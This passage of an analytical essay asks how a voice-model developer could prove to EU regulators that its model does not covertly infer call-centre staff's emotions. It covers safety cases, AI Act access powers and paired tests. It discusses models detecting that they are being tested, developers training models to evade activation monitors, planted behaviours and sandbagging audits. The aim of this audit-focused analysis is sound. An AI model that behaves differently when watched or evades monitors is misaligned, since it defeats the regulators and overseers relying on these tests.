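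The comparison with ordinary sessions is rough, since two out of 50 is consistent with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%. The researchers also warn that the measure is useful only for comparisons, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. But the measure rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. It also fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they rewrote to be more realistic.

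These results show that Claude often detects that it is being tested, but they don't show that this changed its behaviour. Although nothing obvious would lead a voice model to hide its response to an angry employee, its developer could accidentally train it to do so. If the developer penalised notes that responded to anger, but used only actors' studio recordings in that training, the model might learn to ignore anger in studio recordings while still responding to it in real phone calls. The next test with actors would then miss that response.

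This problem affects the paired call-centre test more than the review of 3,000 notes. The notes came from real calls, and the model wrote them before anyone chose them for review, so there was no test to recognise. In the paired test, actors read the same script twice in a quiet room. For the paired test, the developer could play the recordings through a phone line, add the usual background noise, and keep some scripts and actors out of all training.

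Models seem less likely to consider that they are being tested when the test is more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) realistically simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in a standard auditing tool. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also examines how well models can distinguish a test from real use. A developer could check how well its voice model can do this before relying on the paired test.

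### Honest and dishonest developers

The calculations above assume an honest developer that wants to know the answer but may get it wrong. Its main risks are small samples, insensitive tests and wishful thinking, which it can reduce by using larger samples, positive controls and margins fixed in advance.

A dishonest developer can make the test results misleading. It could leave out calls from the customers with the angriest staff, run the test ten times and report the best result, or submit a different model from the one it sells. The rule of three would still give an upper limit of 0.1% for 3,000 clean notes, but that limit would apply only to the notes the developer chose to show.

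A dishonest developer could also tamper with the model itself. Developers can train models to evade monitors of their activations, and theory shows that testing cannot find some planted behaviours. The positive controls offer little protection, because a detection rate measured on an honest team's models doesn't apply to a model built to pass the tests.

So anyone who makes a claim such as "at most 0.25% of notes" must also say whose honesty it assumes. If a regulator doubts the developer's honesty, a larger sample from the same developer won't help. The regulator needs to know that someone else chose the calls and that the tested model is the one writing notes about employees.

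## Presenting the evidence to a regulator

A regulator who receives probe scores, paired tests and note reviews still has to work out what they prove. Dangerous industries usually address this problem with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property, with evidence for each step. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The format also suits a claim that an inference is absent, because the developer has to write down its assumptions.

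### Arguing that a system cannot do something

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published model for the developer's argument. It gives a template for arguing that a system cannot do something even without safeguards (an inability argument). A developer could instead argue that safeguards prevent the system from doing it (a control argument), or that the system could do it but reliably won't (a trustworthiness argument).

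The template uses hacking as its example. The top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is too broad to test. The template breaks this claim into scenarios, such as the model helping a technical non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure. It then replaces each scenario with something testable, such as a set of hacking puzzles and a score that the non-expert must not reach with the model's help, and uses the test result as the evidence for the claims above it.

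Each of these steps depends on a side-claim. The list of scenarios must cover everything important, and the puzzles must resemble the real hacking they replace. The template also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on.

Some side-claims have no supporting evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that a test can underestimate a model in only two ways, either because the testers don't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperforms. The call-centre developer will similarly have to assume that it has thought of every way an employee's mood could show up in a note.

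Proponents of this kind of argument do not present it as proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketched an inability argument slightly earlier, does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. Goemans and colleagues defend the format with the more modest claim that it makes the reasoning explicit, so critics can say which step they reject.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also notes that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Maintaining the case matters more for a voice model than for a reactor because the developer may replace the model several times a year. The template already includes protocols for revising the case when circumstances change and for taking the system offline quickly.

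### The call-centre case as an argument

The developer should start by replacing "the model does not infer staff emotions" with the narrower claim that an employee's tone of voice has no material effect on the notes. This claim should cover only one version of the product, the standard instructions, the languages tested, and calls made in March. The table sets out the argument, using the invented results from the earlier tests.

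| Level | Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | What would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | At most 0.25% of notes describe an employee's mood | Reviewers found none in 3,000 random notes | The sample came from all customers | A later sample that pushes the limit above 0.25% |
| Used | Tone changes the rate of "stay calm" tips by less than one point | A gap of 0.4 points in 20,000 pairs | Acted anger resembles real anger | A new version that fails the test, or a customer's instruction to consider mood |
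| Encoded | The model that writes the notes never receives the employee's voice | Records of the model's inputs, and identical transcripts in 940 of 1,000 pairs | The product on sale works the same way | Audio reaching the model, or transcripts with labels such as "[sighs]" |

The last column has to be specific enough to act on. For example, if one of next month's 3,000 notes described an employee's mood, the upper limit would rise to about 0.37% under the same cautious assumptions, and the developer would have to withdraw or restate the 0.25% claim.

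The table leaves out the traces of mood that may remain in the transcription software and in the words of the call. The argument for the general model also relies on control rather than inability. The model might well infer emotion from sound if it received any, so the argument holds only while the transcription step stays in place.

The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from actors to employees. The identical transcripts and the 0.4-point gap both come from actors reading scripts. Angry employees may mumble, cut words short or shout over the customer in ways the actors did not. The software would then transcribe their speech differently, and information about tone would reach the model more often than the test suggests.

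The developer could check this with real calls in which listeners heard anger. Actors would re-read the employee's words calmly over the same kind of phone line, and the developer would compare the transcripts of the original and re-read calls. It would also need to repeat the test with ordinary calls, because a change of speaker alone will alter some transcripts. Until it has done this, it should mark this step as assumed.

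Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later work should attach probabilities. Suppose the whole case needs six claims to hold, and a regulator gives each a 95% chance (an invented figure). If the claims are independent, the chance that all six hold is $0.95^6$, or about 74%. If they are not, it can lie anywhere between two limits:

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all hold}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

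Here $p_i$ is the probability of claim $i$, and the limits are 70% and 95%. If the regulator gives a 60% chance to the claim that results from actors also hold for employees, the probability of the whole case cannot exceed 60%, however many recordings support the other claims. More recordings by the same actors would therefore be a poor use of the developer's money.

### A precedent in data protection

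European regulators already ask developers to document that a model lacks a given property. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The opinion considers developers who claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR.

The Board considers such a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals is insignificant, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, is too. A developer therefore can't assume that its model is anonymous, but it doesn't have to prove that extracting personal data is impossible. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must document its safeguards and its tests against known attacks. If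 the documents don't show that the measures work, an authority may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability.

Much of this would apply to covert inference. A developer can use upper limits and fixed margins to show an "insignificant likelihood" of it, but not to show that it never happens. The phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" would help determine how much further training a tester should try before accepting that the product cannot name emotions. The tests should differ depending on whether the user is a manager with only a chat window or a customer who can retrain the model.

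However, the Opinion concerns people in the training data, whereas the call-centre claim concerns people in the input. A tester can also confirm that an extraction attack worked by comparing the extracted text with the training data. Covert inference often leaves nothing as definite to check, so a test that finds no sign of it is less convincing.

### Who supervises the developer

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement widened on 2 August 2026 to cover general-purpose models and prohibited practices. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the Act alongside national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in July 2026, divided enforcement between Brussels and the member states.

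Under *Article 75* in the European Commission's current text of the Act, if one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone supervises that company's obligations for the system. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and some systems provided by financial institutions or the police. The AI Office's exclusive role extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

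If the call-centre developer built its own general model, the AI Office supervises the developer and national authorities supervise the call centres. If the developer built the product on another company's model, national authorities supervise both the developer and the call centres, and the AI Office deals with the company that made the model.

The first arrangement divides the evidence between two regulators. An employee who suspects that her appraisal reflects her tone of voice would probably complain to a national authority, while the AI Office supervises the company that can explain the notes. The national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

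### What the authorities can demand

The AI Office starts with documents when it examines a general-purpose model. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer risks a fine if it repeats, without evidence, the claim that its model "does not infer emotions".

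*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The article mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. This access should cover probing, steering and ablation. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have.

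According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

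The new Article 75a gives the AI Office separate powers over systems under its exclusive supervision. The Office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain the system and keep relevant data. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU and appoint outside auditors. It may act on a complaint or on its own initiative.

It is unclear whether the AI Office could use its most detailed access powers to enforce the emotion ban. Article 92 lists access to weights and system state, but it covers models, while the ban covers systems. A developer could argue that the AI Office must therefore rely on the less detailed wording of Article 75a. The AI Office could reply that Article 92 refers to a provider's obligations under the whole Act, and that "access" in Article 75a is broad enough to include activations. The second reply seems stronger, since an authority can hardly check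 how a system works if the company decides which parts it may see.

*Article 74* gives national authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, but only for high-risk systems. They can obtain source code only to check whether a system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after other methods have proved insufficient. The coaching product may well be high-risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview puts tools for managing workers in that category. But the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, and they are separate from the emotion ban.

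A national authority investigating a possible breach of the ban therefore has to rely mainly on general product law, Regulation 2019/1020. This lets it demand technical information, inspect premises without warning, obtain a product under a false identity, and reverse-engineer it. If the authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply, within 30 days, any information that the Office considers relevant.

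### Requests and cases so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

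None of the reported requests concerned inferred emotions or traits, and there appears to be no reported decision on either under the Act. The nearest development is in Denmark, where the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, including in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

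An older case under the GDPR is closer to this situation. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints over software that analysed emotions in recorded customer-service calls. The bank had bought the software for that purpose, so the authority did not have to show that a general model was making an inference nobody had asked for. There is no precedent for a case that requires showing this.

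### What each level of access can verify

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. Auditors with access to a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently, examine how the model produces an answer and train it further. The researchers also want auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

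| Access | What an outsider could check in the call-centre case | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product | Whether notes differ between angry and calm recordings | Whether customers get the same model |
| Activations, read only | Whether probes or decoders find mood | Whether the model uses it |
| Activations, with permission to change them | Whether removing anger closes the gap between the notes | Whether another direction or layer also carries mood |
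| Weights | How much training the model needs before it names emotions | How the developer trained it |
| Training data and records | Whether raters preferred gentler notes for upset employees, and whether test recordings leaked into training | What the model learned from the data |

The EU's rules cover these levels unevenly. The implementing regulation has an open-ended list that includes weights and system state but not training data, which is listed in Article 74 without weights. To get evidence at every level in the table, regulators would have to combine several powers, and two authorities might have to be involved.

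Developers object that giving auditors access to weights exposes their most valuable property to theft. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own analyses through a secure interface without being able to copy the model. That would be enough for most of the tests in the table, including further training if it ran on the developer's servers.

More access does not guarantee a better result. In the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, permission to train the models helped the auditors only a little. A regulator may also need less access, depending on what the developer claims. For example, to check that the notes model receives only transcripts, a regulator needs records of the model's inputs and a way to confirm that they are genuine, but does not need access to the model's activations.

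### Who chooses the tests, and on which model

A developer that chooses its own tests can favour easy ones without lying about any result. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice of tests. For the call centre, the regulator could go further and write the scripts itself, hire the actors and keep the recordings secret until the day of the test. It should also set the margin for the paired test.

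The implementing regulation lets the European Commission appoint independent experts for its evaluations of models. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert's independence but does not choose the expert. The Commission may not have enough staff and experts to use these powers often. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties on providers still rest on the providers' own declarations.

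The regulator also has to know that the model it is testing is the one that writes real notes. The developer can record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. It should do the same for the transcription software and the instructions, because a change to either can alter the notes. An inspector with access to the servers can then recompute the hashes and compare them with the recorded ones.

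A matching file on a server does not prove that the server uses it for every customer, so the inspector can pick logged calls at random and rerun them on the tested version. The new notes may differ by chance, but the inspector can check whether the tested version assigns the same probabilities to the words of the original note as the original call did. If the developer used a different model for 1% of calls, and every replay of such a call revealed a mismatch, 300 replays would expose it with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. This works only if the logs are genuine, so the inspector should also make some calls of its own through an ordinary customer account.

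The Commission can also require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access to a model during an evaluation. This makes it harder for the provider to learn what the test contains and prepare for it, though a model may still detect that a recording is artificial.

The developer needs new evidence after every update. It could rerun the paired test automatically for small changes, and repeat the whole set of tests when it replaces the model or the transcription software. It needs new recordings each time, or it will gradually tune the product to the old ones. Before testing on live calls, the developer also needs to check that the tests are legal, because the Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

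### Whether interpretability should count as evidence

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on interpretability, the study of models' internals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including ones nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also noted that opaque models can't be used for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, because the law requires explanations for them.

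In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubted that either interpretability or black-box testing would soon give high confidence that an advanced model was not deceiving people. Interpretability tools make errors and miss parts of what a model computes, so not finding deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still considered interpretability useful as one of several layers of protection.

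Nanda's argument is about deception, but it applies at least as well to inferring mood. A deceptive plan might need many connected steps, any of which could reveal it, while a model may need only a slight shift along one direction in its activations to respond to an employee's anger.

The two positions have since moved closer. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced a shift from reverse-engineering whole models to methods shown to work on practical tasks. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) still treats interpretability as central, but alongside better training, monitoring of models in use and transparency laws. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both positions. Anthropic's autoencoders revealed that a model had inferred that a user spoke Russian, which nobody would have tested for, but their output also includes false details and omissions.

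This suggests that a regulator should treat positive and negative findings differently. If a probe finds a representation of anger and ablating that representation closes the gap between the notes, that is strong evidence against the developer. A scan that finds nothing deserves little weight unless the same tools have detected planted inferences of similar strength. The regulator should also avoid announcing which probe it will use, because a developer could train the model to pass it, much as Liu and colleagues hid race at a single token.

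### Regulating purposes and effects instead

A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by ignoring the model's internals and asking what a product is for and what it does to people. The harms in call centres give some support to this approach. Pannini and Benassi report that 81.3% of the people surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis (*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, 2026). Union representatives told them that the scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores and feared losing points for their tone or accent.

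These workers can know that a score affects their pay without a probe. A right to see the criteria and challenge the result would help them whether the software inferred anger, measured volume or made a mistake. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct errors and staff could contest scores. Such rules are also cheaper to enforce, and they still work when a developer replaces one kind of model with another.

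But individual complaints will not reveal small effects. An employee who gets a few more "stay calm" tips than a colleague cannot know that her voice caused them, and even the developer needed 1,000 pairs of recordings to detect the original effect. A rule about purposes would also miss such effects. And people who regard the inference itself as an intrusion will want it to stop even if it never affects anyone's pay.

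Paired tests resolve most of the first objection, since they measure effects that no employee could notice. A regulator could therefore require them from every provider that sells a product for assessing or coaching staff, and use its powers over weights and activations only for products that fail or whose developers it distrusts. Paired tests would still miss an inference that has no effect today but could have one after a small change to the product. To cover that case, the regulator would need either access to the model's internals or a new paired test after every change.
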